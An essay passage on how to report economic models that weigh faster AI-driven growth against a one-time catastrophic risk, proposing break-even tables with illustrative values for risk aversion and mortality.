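A good report of a growth–risk model would give ranges for its inputs, explain where they came from, and state the break-even conditions. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, already calls for something similar. Its "switching values" are the values at which a proposal would stop being worthwhile.

For Jones's gamble on 10% growth, such a table could look like this:

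| One-time risk | Adopt if γ is below (mortality stays at 1%) | If γ is 2, adopt if AI cuts yearly mortality to |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.45 | No cut needed |
| 5% | 1.98 | Just under 1% |
| 10% | 1.51 | 0.89% |
| 20% | 1.19 | 0.69% |
| 30% | 1.05 | 0.48% |

This is more useful than a cutoff of 4.9%, and it needs no probabilities for the inputs. A reader who thinks the risk is 10% and γ is about 2 can see that cutting mortality by about a ninth would be enough to change the answer. They can then ask whether AI is likely to cut mortality that much, which is a question for medical researchers as much as for economists.

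Conclusions about direction also need their conditions stated. The claim that more patience favours caution needs the exception that it reverses in Jones's model when AI lengthens lives. The claim that more safety research lowers the risk should include how much time and money the research takes, since delay has its own risks.

Break-even values depend on the formula, so a report should recalculate them with at least one alternative formula. For instance, with γ at 2, letting AI double the range of products raised the break-even value for a tenfold gain from 13% to 56%. A table that varied only γ and the risk would not show that difference.
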